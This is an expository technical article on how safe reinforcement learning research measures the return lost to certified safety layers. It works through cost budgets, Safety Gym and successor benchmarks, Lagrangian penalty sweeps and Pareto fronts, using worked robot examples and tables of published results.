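# Measuring what certified safety layers cost in reinforcement learning: return, violations, interventions and task success

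## What a safety layer can cost, and the quantities used to measure it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rewards from one attempt at the task (an episode) add up to the return. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the average return.

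A robot that learns by trial and error will sooner or later drive into a wall, which matters little in a simulator but a great deal in a warehouse. A certified safety layer sits between the agent and the environment. It lets through only actions proved safe under a stated model of that environment, and blocks or changes all others. Some of the blocked actions would have helped with the task, so the agent may finish with a lower return than it would have without the layer. How much lower depends on the task and the layer, but also on what the experimenter counts and which other agent is used for comparison.

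### Return, cost and the budget

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of every possible next state from the current state and action. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that safety research should standardise on an extension, the constrained Markov decision process, which attaches a second number to each step: the cost. In their experiments the cost is 1 if anything unsafe happens during the step and 0 if not. Let R(π) stand for the average return of a policy π, and C(π) for its average total cost per episode. The problem is then:

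maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the cost budget, and a person has to choose it.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons against the simpler approach of subtracting a fixed penalty for unsafe events from the reward. First, nobody can tell before training which penalty weight will give the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a fixed weight that eventually produces a safe policy does not control what the agent does while it is still learning. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight automatically, raising it while the agent exceeds its budget and lowering it otherwise.

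The budget limits an average, unlike a certificate. A budget of ten unsafe steps per episode allows a policy that takes ten unsafe steps in every episode, and also one that takes none in 99 episodes and a thousand in the hundredth. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that designers usually set the threshold above zero, which is incompatible with a hard constraint on every state. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the stricter problem a state-wise constrained Markov decision process, in which the limit on cost holds at each step rather than on average.

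*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. Nguyen et al. note that this amounts to a constrained process with a budget of zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero rules out even rare failures. In theory, then, a certificate is an extreme case of a budget. In practice, a Lagrangian learner approaches its budget during training, with no proof that it will stay there, while a certificate applies from the first step, provided that its model covers the real system's behavior.

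### Four designs

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that safety layers share despite their different mathematics. A monitor decides whether the proposed action preserves safety. A fallback policy, which many authors call a backup policy, can keep the system safe from its current state. An intervention scheme determines what happens to an action that fails the check.

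A shield is the version for models that a computer can search exhaustively, often with finitely many states. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical form. The designer works out from which states the agent can avoid the bad states for ever. The shield then allows any action that leads only to such states and replaces every other action with an allowed one. Checking each action in this way guarantees safety for the whole run. The shield is also as permissive as such a guarantee allows, because it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Its drawback is that it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of eventually reaching a bad state, if no later choice can remove that chance.

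A barrier filter suits systems with continuous motion, such as cars and drones. The designer supplies a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For a vehicle heading towards a wall, one candidate is the distance to the wall minus the distance the vehicle needs to stop. At every control cycle the filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies

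dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h may fall quickly; at the edge it may not fall at all. For many mechanical systems this is a small optimisation problem that a computer solves in real time. Finding h in the first place is the hard part, as Wang and colleagues stress. Many different functions satisfy the condition for one and the same system, and the safe sets they describe are often smaller than the largest possible one.

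*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced the predictive safety filter, which needs no explicit map of the safe set. At each time step, the filter searches for a plan of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. Every state in the plan must satisfy the constraints, and the plan must end in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, it passes unchanged. If the search fails, the system follows its previous plan, which already leads to the terminal set. N affects performance because the filter does not pass an action if every safe plan that begins with it needs more than N steps to reach the terminal set.

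The robust formulation, which can be combined with any of these designs, replaces the single model with a set of models and requires safety under the worst of them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds this set from data. The method samples each action in each state many times, computes an interval around every transition probability, and constructs a shield that satisfies the safety requirement for all probabilities inside the intervals. With high confidence, the set contains the true model. The drawback is that the shield must also guard against the false models in the set.

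### What experimenters measure

Return is the most common measure of performance, but it has no natural unit. It depends on how the reward function is written, so two tasks with the same goal can have returns on quite different scales. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each method's return by that of an unconstrained agent. Task success, the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task, such as reaching a goal, avoids part of this problem. It is easy to interpret but coarse, because a drone that takes twice as long to reach its target still counts as a success.

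The basic measure of safety is the cost per episode, C(π), of the finished policy. Training violations have to be measured separately, because an agent can end up safe after thousands of crashes that C(π) doesn't include. Some authors count the violations over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which can be compared with the budget. They concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. A certified layer should have no violations at any point, and any violation means that the model or the proof was wrong.

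The intervention rate measures how often, or how strongly, the layer changes the agent's proposed actions. For most of the layers it compares, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) uses the share of steps in an episode at which the layer altered the action. The rate does not measure how much the layer reduces task performance, because a correction may reduce it a lot, a little or not at all. An agent that has learned to propose only permitted actions will have a rate of zero, even if those actions make it slow.

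A Pareto plot shows safety and performance together by placing each policy at its average cost and average return. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both and strictly better on one, and the policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Along the front, higher return comes only with higher cost. Ray and colleagues use much the same rule to rank agents that meet the cost budget, with cost rate in place of final cost. A policy with a safety layer whose certificate holds has zero cost, so it lies at the edge of the plot. The rest of the front shows how much return other methods gain by tolerating some unsafe events, but it does not explain the certified policy's return.

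### Three gaps

To explain that, it helps to compare four policies for the same task. The first is the best policy with no safety requirement at all; call it free. The second, safe, is the best policy that meets the requirement. The third, certified, is the best policy that the layer admits. The fourth, deployed, is the one that training actually produced, running behind its layer. The total loss then splits exactly:

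R(free) − R(deployed) = [R(free) − R(safe)] + [R(safe) − R(certified)] + [R(certified) − R(deployed)]

None of the three brackets can be negative, because each of the first three policies is the best of a set that contains the next. Krasowski and colleagues state the underlying relation for single actions. In any state, the provably safe actions are a subset of the safe actions, which are a subset of all actions. The check may reject a safe action, but it never passes an unsafe one. It can reject safe actions because verification usually over-estimates the set of states an action could lead to, and this larger set can overlap the forbidden region even when the true set does not.

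The first bracket is the return lost to the safety requirement itself. Oh and colleagues define the "best safe policy" using the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every possible outcome stays in that set, and the best safe policy is the best of those that use only safe actions. No method that meets the requirement can do better, so it makes little sense to blame a particular layer for this part of the loss. The loss may also be close to zero in a task such as holding a drone steady, where the most rewarding state lies well inside the safe set and a perfect agent would have no reason to leave it.

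The second bracket is conservatism, the loss from rejecting safe actions that the layer cannot prove safe. A barrier function with a small safe set, a short planning horizon and a wide set of models all add to it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are unusual in putting a bound on it. Suppose that no policy's total return exceeds B in absolute value. Under their assumptions the best policy behind the shield then falls short of the best safe policy by at most 2Bε. One part of ε comes from using an approximate certificate where an exact one exists. The other is

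ηH / (κ + ηH)

where η measures the mismatch between the learned models and the true one, H bounds the expected time until an episode is settled one way or the other, and κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety threshold in the worst case. More data shrinks η and so tightens the bound. But where the margin κ is thin, ε approaches 1 and the bound becomes empty, as two returns between −B and B cannot differ by more than 2B anyway.

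When a requirement permits some risk, an ordinary shield cannot always avoid ruling out safe policies. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state example in which a coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, each offering a harmless action and a fatal one. The requirement is that the probability of disaster be at most 0.5, so a policy is safe if it takes the fatal action in only one of the two states, but not if it takes it in both. In any single run, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other state. To guarantee safety, it must block the fatal action in at least one state, which rules out a safe policy and can reduce the return if the reward favours that policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the agent to choose, along with its action, how much of the remaining permitted risk to assign to each possible next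 state. With that information and an exact certificate, their shield can allow every policy that is safe for the whole set of models.

The third bracket covers learning and interaction. Training may stop too early or settle on a mediocre policy, as it may without any layer. The layer can also hurt performance. Wang and colleagues warn that a filter that switches abruptly to its fallback can cause chattering, a rapid oscillation that occurs when the agent keeps driving towards the edge of the safe set and the filter keeps pushing it back. The layer can also help by sparing the agent useless experience. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained behind a perfect filter, one that allows every safe action, can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy.

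### A robot with 4 metres of foresight

Wang and colleagues computed the largest safe set for a model car on a small race track. They found that the set shrinks away from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. The same effect sets the speed limit of a simple robot moving in one dimension.

Suppose the robot must cross a 100 m hall as fast as it can without ever hitting an obstacle. Its top speed is 5 m/s, its sensor has a range of 4 m, and stationary obstacles may stand anywhere. The time it takes to get up to speed and any delay in reacting are small enough to ignore here. A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so it can stop within 4 m if its speed is no more than √(8a).

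| Policy | Speed | Time for 100 m | Extra time | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best with no safety requirement | 5 m/s | 20 s | | |
| Best safe policy (true braking, 2 m/s²) | 4 m/s | 25 s | 5 s | Price of the requirement |
| Best policy the certificate admits (assumed braking, 1 m/s²) | 2.83 m/s | 35.4 s | 10.4 s | Conservatism |
| Learned and deployed | 2.5 m/s on average | 40 s | 4.6 s | Learning and interaction |

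The robot takes 40 seconds to cross, twice as long as it would with no regard for safety. Only a quarter of the 20 extra seconds is due to the safety requirement itself. More than half comes from the engineer's decision to certify for braking at 1 m/s², perhaps because nobody had tested the brakes on a wet floor.

Each gap also has its own remedy. A sensor with a range of 6.25 m would eliminate the time lost to the requirement, because the robot could then stop safely from top speed. Brake tests that justified assuming a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² would raise the certified speed to 3.46 m/s and cut the time lost to conservatism from 10.4 s to 3.9 s. More training could recover at most the remaining 4.6 s. An engineer who knows only the 20 s total cannot tell which of these remedies to choose.

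The example also shows that the intervention rate can be a poor guide to return. One robot might take 40 s because it learned to cruise at 2.5 m/s, in which case the layer never acts. Another might command 5 m/s throughout and alternate between acceleration and forced braking, with the same average speed. Their returns are equal, but their intervention rates are at opposite ends of the scale.

A budget for collisions would change the comparison. Suppose an obstacle stands in the robot's way in one crossing out of fifty. A robot moving at 5 m/s hits it, so it averages 0.02 collisions per crossing. A budget of 0.05 allows this, so the best permitted time is 20 s and the safety requirement appears to add no time. An agent trained under that budget would easily beat the certified robot, but it would be solving an easier problem.

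### The sum that papers report

Most papers report none of the three gaps separately. They train one agent with the layer and one without it, and report the difference in their scores. They do this because nobody can compute the best policy of any kind in a complicated simulator, so the first three policies in the table have no known score. But the baseline, the agent without the layer, is also trained and falls short of the best policy too. The reported difference is therefore the sum of the three gaps minus the baseline's shortfall.

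That last term can be large enough to matter. If the unconstrained baseline had been badly trained and needed 30 s, the reported loss would be 10 s instead of 20 s. If it had needed 45 s, the safety layer would seem to have made the robot faster. Published baselines do fall short of the best attainable return. Ray and colleagues measure against an unconstrained agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. TRPO, another unconstrained algorithm, collected about 9% more return on average over the same 18 tasks, so a loss measured against the PPO agent is too small by at least that difference.

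Some experiments isolate part of the performance lost to a safety layer. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues train one agent behind a shield computed from the exact model and others behind shields computed from sampled data. The difference in return arises mostly because shields are more conservative when the model isn't known exactly. In their three test environments, it narrows as the samples accumulate, up to 20,000 for each state and action. At the smallest sample sizes in a slippery version of Pacman, the uncertainty was so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, so there was no return to report. Wang and colleagues put different filters around the same controller. Because nothing learns the task in that comparison, differences in progress reflect the filters and how they interact with the controller. Neither design measures how much performance is lost to the safety requirement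 itself, which would take an estimate of the best safe policy and of the best unsafe one.

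## Safety Gym: return and cost against a budget

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate scores for performance and safety. Ray and colleagues built it because papers on safe exploration used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made their methods hard to compare. None of the algorithms they tested is certified. But later benchmarks adopted their tasks and cost budget, so a certified layer tested on these tasks is compared with agents that are allowed to be unsafe some of the time.

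### Robots, tasks and dangers

The benchmark has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk before it can complete any task. Each robot faces three tasks: moving to a series of goal positions, pressing whichever button lights up, and pushing a box to a series of goals. The agent earns reward for progress towards the target as well as for reaching it.

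Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has nothing unsafe, level 1 has some dangers, and level 2 is dense with them. The 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 are meant for measuring safe learning.

The most common danger is a hazard, a circle on the floor that the robot must not enter. Hazards offer no physical resistance, so an agent that ignores cost can drive through them. The other dangers are fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator randomly rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

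The cost of a step is at most 1, however many things the robot hits, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Safety Gym lets the user choose the budget. Ray and colleagues chose 25 per episode, which lets an agent spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe.

### Three metrics and a ranking rule

For each training run, Ray and colleagues record the average return R, the average cost per episode C, and the cost rate ρ over all of training. An agent whose cost exceeds the budget ranks below every agent that meets it, regardless of return. Among agents that meet the budget, dominance depends on return and cost rate, not final cost.

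Averages over environments use scores relative to an unconstrained PPO agent in the same environment:

normalised return = R / R(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

Here d is the budget and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO averages 100 unsafe steps per episode against a budget of 25. An agent that averages 40 has a violation of 15/75, or 0.2, and any agent that averages 25 or fewer has a violation of zero. A run under budget can't offset one over it, so an average violation even slightly above zero means that at least one run ended over budget.

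These are the averages over all 18 environments, with three random seeds (independent training runs) in each:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO (unconstrained) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a version of TRPO that computes a new penalty weight at every update. It keeps most of the return but removes only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attribute this result to approximation errors in its updates. TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate, so neither dominates the other.

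### Why the missing 70% is not the price of safety

The two Lagrangian methods lose 67% and 76% of PPO's return. These losses would measure the effect of the safety requirement itself only if the Lagrangian agents were the best possible within the budget, and nobody knows the best return within the budget on any of these tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, likewise notes that an agent already within its budget on CRAX's tasks can still raise its return with a better strategy.

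The results for each robot suggest that much of the loss comes from poor learning.

| Robot | TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point | 1.436 | 0.348 | 0.565 |
| Car | 1.158 | 0.373 | 0.374 |
| Doggo | 0.688 | 0.0 | 0.054 |

Doggo, a four-legged robot, learned to walk and score well under unconstrained PPO but achieved almost nothing with a budget. Ray and colleagues think it more likely that the algorithms struggled to learn safe walking than that the robot can't do these tasks within 25 unsafe steps, and they call for better algorithms. Without Doggo, TRPO-Lagrangian's average return rises to 0.47, and the apparent loss of return due to safety falls from 67% to 53%.

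On the Point robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.652 lower than PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian had the same budget and a smaller violation, but its return was 0.217 higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. This suggests that at least about a third of PPO-Lagrangian's lost return was due to the algorithm rather than the budget. With three seeds per environment, the estimate is rough, and a better algorithm could only raise it.

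TRPO-Lagrangian's loss of return looks smaller when the baseline is PPO. Its return on Point is 44% lower than PPO's, but 61% lower than that of unconstrained TRPO, which is the more natural comparison. Ray and colleagues warn that they tuned the algorithms by hand and that the results don't show the best each can do.

### Successors with different yardsticks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark on newer software and added robots and tasks, including some that reward a robot for running fast but add cost when it breaks a speed limit. It still divides return by PPO's return, but it divides cost by the cost limit. A cost score of 1 or less means the agent stayed within the limit, and lower scores count as better only above 1.

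*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses TRPO as the reference for return, cost and cost rate. All the tested methods build on TRPO so that differences come from the safety component. The target cost is zero for all the safe methods.

The same behaviour gets quite different scores under the three systems. Suppose that the budget is 25 and that the unconstrained agent, whether PPO or TRPO, averages 100 unsafe steps:

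| Unsafe steps per episode | Violation, Safety Gym | Cost, Safety-Gymnasium | Cost, GUARD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

A cost of 0.5 is comfortably compliant in Safety-Gymnasium, while in GUARD it means half as many violations as a reckless agent.

The return scores differ too. When Zhao and colleagues compare methods across tasks, they cap normalised return at 1, so a safe agent can never appear to beat TRPO. If any value is negative, they shift all values up by an amount based on the lowest value in the experiment, so a method's score can depend on how badly the worst of the other methods performed.

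The cap matters because safe agents sometimes collect more return than PPO, the unconstrained baseline. In three of the 20 navigation tasks for which Ji and colleagues report results, at least one method did so within the cost limit. The largest gap was in pushing a box with the Point robot, where RCPO, a Lagrangian method, collected 5.3 times PPO's return at 94% of the permitted cost. A safety requirement can't raise the best attainable return, so PPO must have reached less than a fifth of it on that task, and any loss measured against PPO there would be meaningless.

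The measured loss in return can also depend on the implementation of the algorithm. On the speed-limit task for a humanoid robot, Ji and colleagues' version of PPO-Lagrangian kept 72% of PPO's return and OpenAI's original code kept 7%, although both stayed within the cost limit.

The speed-limit tasks nevertheless come closest to showing that obeying a safety limit itself lowers return. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and return by 45%. On the version with a four-legged ant robot, seven of the eight constrained methods ended between 51% and 55% of PPO's return, all within the limit. Because these methods work differently, their similar returns are most likely close to the best that the speed limit allows, although the methods could share a weakness. A large loss also makes sense because these tasks reward speed, which the limit restricts. Returns vary much more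 between methods in the navigation tasks, where an agent can often steer around a danger.

### Return when the budget is zero

A certified layer permits no violations, so the most relevant results come from agents trained with a budget at or near zero. Simply lowering the budget works badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that with a limit close to zero, an agent often either stops improving or exceeds the limit anyway. A single mistake in an episode of thousands of steps breaks the constraint, and the total cost doesn't show which action caused the violation. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian did worse on both reward and safety with a budget of 2 than with a budget of 25.

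Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain why such failures can occur even when safe behaviour is rewarding. With a budget of zero, cost can't fall below the budget, so a Lagrangian method's penalty weight can only rise. If the weight starts too small, the agent is unsafe for a long time, and if it grows too large, the agent becomes too cautious and stays that way.

CPO fails differently, because when it finds no policy within reach that meets the constraint, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which the agent can enter a second state that offers a safe, rewarding action and an unsafe one. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. CPO never becomes more likely to enter than it was at the start, because staying out always reduces cost faster. It can end up perfectly safe but with almost none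 of the return that a perfectly safe agent could earn.

Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible in one step (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. For tasks with finitely many states, they prove that an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best return at that cost. The practical version relies on approximations and has no such guarantee.

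They also replace the usual metrics. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation at all. Safe reward is the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero. Over seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each, SB-TRPO achieved the following:

| Task | Return | Cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car Circle | 7.5 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 7.5 |
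| Point Push | 0.43 | 8.0 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Car Push | 0.53 | 14 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Point Goal | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Car Goal | 2.1 | 18 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 860 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 49 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 48 |

Every cost in the table is below the usual budget of 25, so SB-TRPO would count as compliant on all seven tasks. But on Point Goal, about a third of its episodes contain a violation, and those episodes average roughly 56 unsafe steps.

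None of the ten methods that Wagner and colleagues compared with SB-TRPO came close to perfect safety on the Push and Goal tasks either. On Point Goal, the safest was C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, with 88% of episodes free of violations. Its average return was −2.5, and a negative return on this task means the agent moved away from the goal. CUP had a higher return, 7.2, but took 110 unsafe steps per episode, and only 15% of its episodes were free of violations.

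Car Circle is the clearest case of an algorithm's failure looking like a loss caused by the safety requirement. The robot earns reward for driving fast around a circle without leaving a marked area. CPO and SB-TRPO were both safe in 99% of episodes, but CPO had a safe reward of 0.96 and SB-TRPO had 7.5. In recordings, CPO's car shuffles back and forth near the centre. CPO missed at least 87% of the return available at that level of safety, and the safety requirement did not cause the shortfall.

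Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the other methods a budget of 15. On Swimmer Velocity, the share of C-TRPO's episodes without a violation fell from 97% to under 1%. They conclude that on the easier tasks the looser limit made agents much less safe without substantially improving reward. Their Car Circle results don't fit this conclusion well, because CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, although only 54% of its episodes were now free of violations. The budget seems to have let CPO escape its trap, but with a loss of safety that SB-TRPO avoided.

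Methods that learn a model of the environment and plan with it can get closer to zero cost. *SafeDreamer* (2023) describes its model-based agent as the first to reach nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium from camera images alone. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* confirms the very low violations in its own comparison, but finds that SafeDreamer sacrifices a lot of reward and fails to learn the Goal tasks with the Doggo and ant robots.

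### A certified layer on a budgeted benchmark

Under Ray and colleagues' rule, a certified layer that works ranks above every agent that exceeds the budget. No agent within the budget can dominate it unless that agent also trained without a violation. The same is true of a robot that stays still in a safe spot, so a good rank doesn't show how much the layer reduces performance.

A safety layer whose certificate holds would allow no unsafe steps during training, and the cost rate does capture this advantage. An agent that exactly meets a budget of 25 throughout training has a cost rate of 0.025. That amounts to 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million for which Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car, and 2.5 million over Doggo's 100 million.

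Comparisons of return are informative mainly when the certified agent does well. If an agent behind a certified layer matches a strong budgeted agent, which has the easier problem, the layer evidently sacrifices little return compared with what current methods achieve. If it earns less, the cause may be the 25 unsafe steps allowed to the budgeted agent, conservatism or poor training, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them. An agent trained for zero cost, such as SB-TRPO, is a fairer comparison, as are the agents that Oh and colleagues trained behind a filter on Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

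The budget remains lenient when converted into a limit for each step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the conversion d(1 − γ), where d is the budget and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much a learner values each step relative to the one before. With the common value of 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes an expected cost of 0.25 per step, or a one-in-four chance of an unsafe event every time the agent acts. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that their method met the specified cost limits on every task they tested, but they note that a limit on expected total cost doesn't explicitly address violations in individual states.

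A certified layer also starts with a model of how the robot moves and where the dangers are, whereas Safety Gym agents learn what is dangerous from a cost signal that appears only after something has gone wrong. Part of any advantage the layer has over a budgeted learner comes from the layer's model.

Layers that learn their model from the cost signal lack this head start. Zhang and colleagues tested one on a Safety Gym task with the Point robot. It predicts an action's cost with a learned linear formula and moves the action to the nearest one it predicts to be safe, much as a barrier filter does but without a proof of safety. The layer barely reduced return because it did almost nothing for safety. The agent with the layer had a return of 13.64 and was unsafe in 5.17% of steps, compared with 13.65 and 5.41% for the unconstrained agent.

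When a layer picks the nearest safe action, whether or not it is certified, which action is nearest depends on how the robot's controls are scaled. Safety Gym scales every control to run from −1 to 1, partly by hand-tuning. Ray and colleagues caution that these choices may not be optimal and that such layers can be sensitive to them. With another scaling, the same layer could choose a different correction and get a different return.

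## Sweeping the penalty weight to trace return against cost

An agent trained under one cost limit gives one point on a plot of return against cost. To see how a stricter or looser limit would change return, experimenters train many agents with different penalty weights, plot the return and cost of each, and discard the dominated points. The remaining points estimate the Pareto front.

The weight, λ, comes from the Lagrangian version of the constrained problem:

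maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

With a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the budget d doesn't affect training. The agent maximises its return minus λ times its cost. If training always found the best policy for each weight, raising λ could never raise cost or return, and no other policy could dominate the result at any weight above zero. So if a sweep produces dominated points, the likely causes are imperfect training, noise, or a training penalty that doesn't match the cost on the plot.

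### A thousand runs for four curves

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) swept the penalty weight λ on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the Point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ and ten random seeds per value, for a total of 1,000 runs of ten million steps each. They recorded return and cost over the last 5% of each run and plotted both against λ. The best weight, λ*, is the one at which the cost curve crosses the limit of 25. Return keeps falling above λ*, so only weights close to it give a high return within the limit.

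The best weight for one task poorly predicts the best weight for another. A revised version of the study adds four speed-limit tasks and corrects for differences in reward scale. At a cost limit of 25, λ* still ranged from 0.73 for pushing a box to 4.33 for pressing buttons. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raised λ* by a third on the circle task and tripled it on the box task.

On the four navigation tasks, return rose almost in a straight line with cost, which may help explain the sensitivity to the penalty weight. On a perfectly straight front, each unit of cost adds the same amount of return. A weight just below that amount would select the riskiest policy, and a weight just above it would select the safest.

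Spoor and colleagues then let the algorithm adjust the weight λ by gradient ascent, the usual Lagrangian update, which changes λ in proportion to the gap between cost and limit. This matched the best fixed weight on the circle and goal tasks and earned more return than it on the button and box tasks, although training on the box task had not fully converged. Agents trained with an adjusted weight first learned to collect reward and then corrected their cost, while those with a fixed weight were cautious from the start. In theory, fixing the weight at its optimal value λ* leads to the same optimum, so the curve from fixed weights probably lies below the true front on the button and box tasks.

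Gradient ascent tends to oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, proposed an update that also reacts to the current size of the violation and to how fast cost is changing. Spoor and colleagues compared the two updates over six seeds, using one setting of the newer method and omitting its rate-of-change term. The table shows the best return each update reached while within the limit, and the share of time steps it spent in violation after first meeting the limit.

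| Task | Return, gradient ascent | Violations | Return, PID | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

Neither update wins throughout. The returns are also somewhat flattering, because they come from the best moment of a fluctuating run.

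The front also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on the circle task, Spoor and colleagues swept 15 weights with SAC, another standard algorithm, and got a less favourable curve than with PPO. A sweep therefore shows what one algorithm achieves on a task, and the best achievable front may be higher.

### Sweeping the budget instead

Experimenters can also vary the cost budget and let the algorithm set the penalty weight, as CRAX does with three budgets. This only works if the algorithm meets the budgets. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tried budgets of 15, 25 and 35 with a Lagrangian method on the top level of a simulated racing task. Return stayed at about 63.8 and cost stayed between 40.7 and 46.5, so the method exceeded every budget and all three gave practically the same point.

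Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give one reason automatic weights are hard to control. For a policy with a given return and cost, the exact solution sets the weight to its maximum if the policy is over budget and to zero if it is under. Gradient ascent softens this by changing the weight in small steps.

The experimenter still has to choose which weights to try. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight, from 0.3 to 1,000, and sets the upper bound at the largest weight up to which return stays above 75% of its unpenalised level. On one task, where a car has to reach goals, even a weight of 0.3 reduced the agent's return by more than a quarter.

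### The policy that no weight selects

Even with perfect training, a sweep of weights can miss part of the front. Suppose a task allows only three policies: a safe one with cost 0 and return 50, a middle one with cost 20 and return 60, and a risky one with cost 40 and return 100. None dominates another. These are their scores, return minus λ times cost, at three weights:

| λ | Safe (0, 50) | Middle (20, 60) | Risky (40, 100) |
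| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 1.25 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The middle policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 0.5 and beats the risky one only if λ is above 2, so no weight makes it the best of the three. The sweep yields the risky policy when λ is below 1.25 and the safe one when it is above. An engineer with a budget of 20 would therefore never learn from the sweep that a policy with return 60 exists.

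On the plot, the middle policy lies below the straight line that joins the other two. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the policies that some weight can select the convex hull, and shows that the Pareto front can contain others. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), a study of assigning language models to roles in a workflow, found that weighted sums of quality and cost could reach only 6 of the 15 points on one benchmark's front, but those six accounted for more than 99.9% of the area under it. Missing the other nine would matter mainly to someone whose budget fell in a gap between the six.

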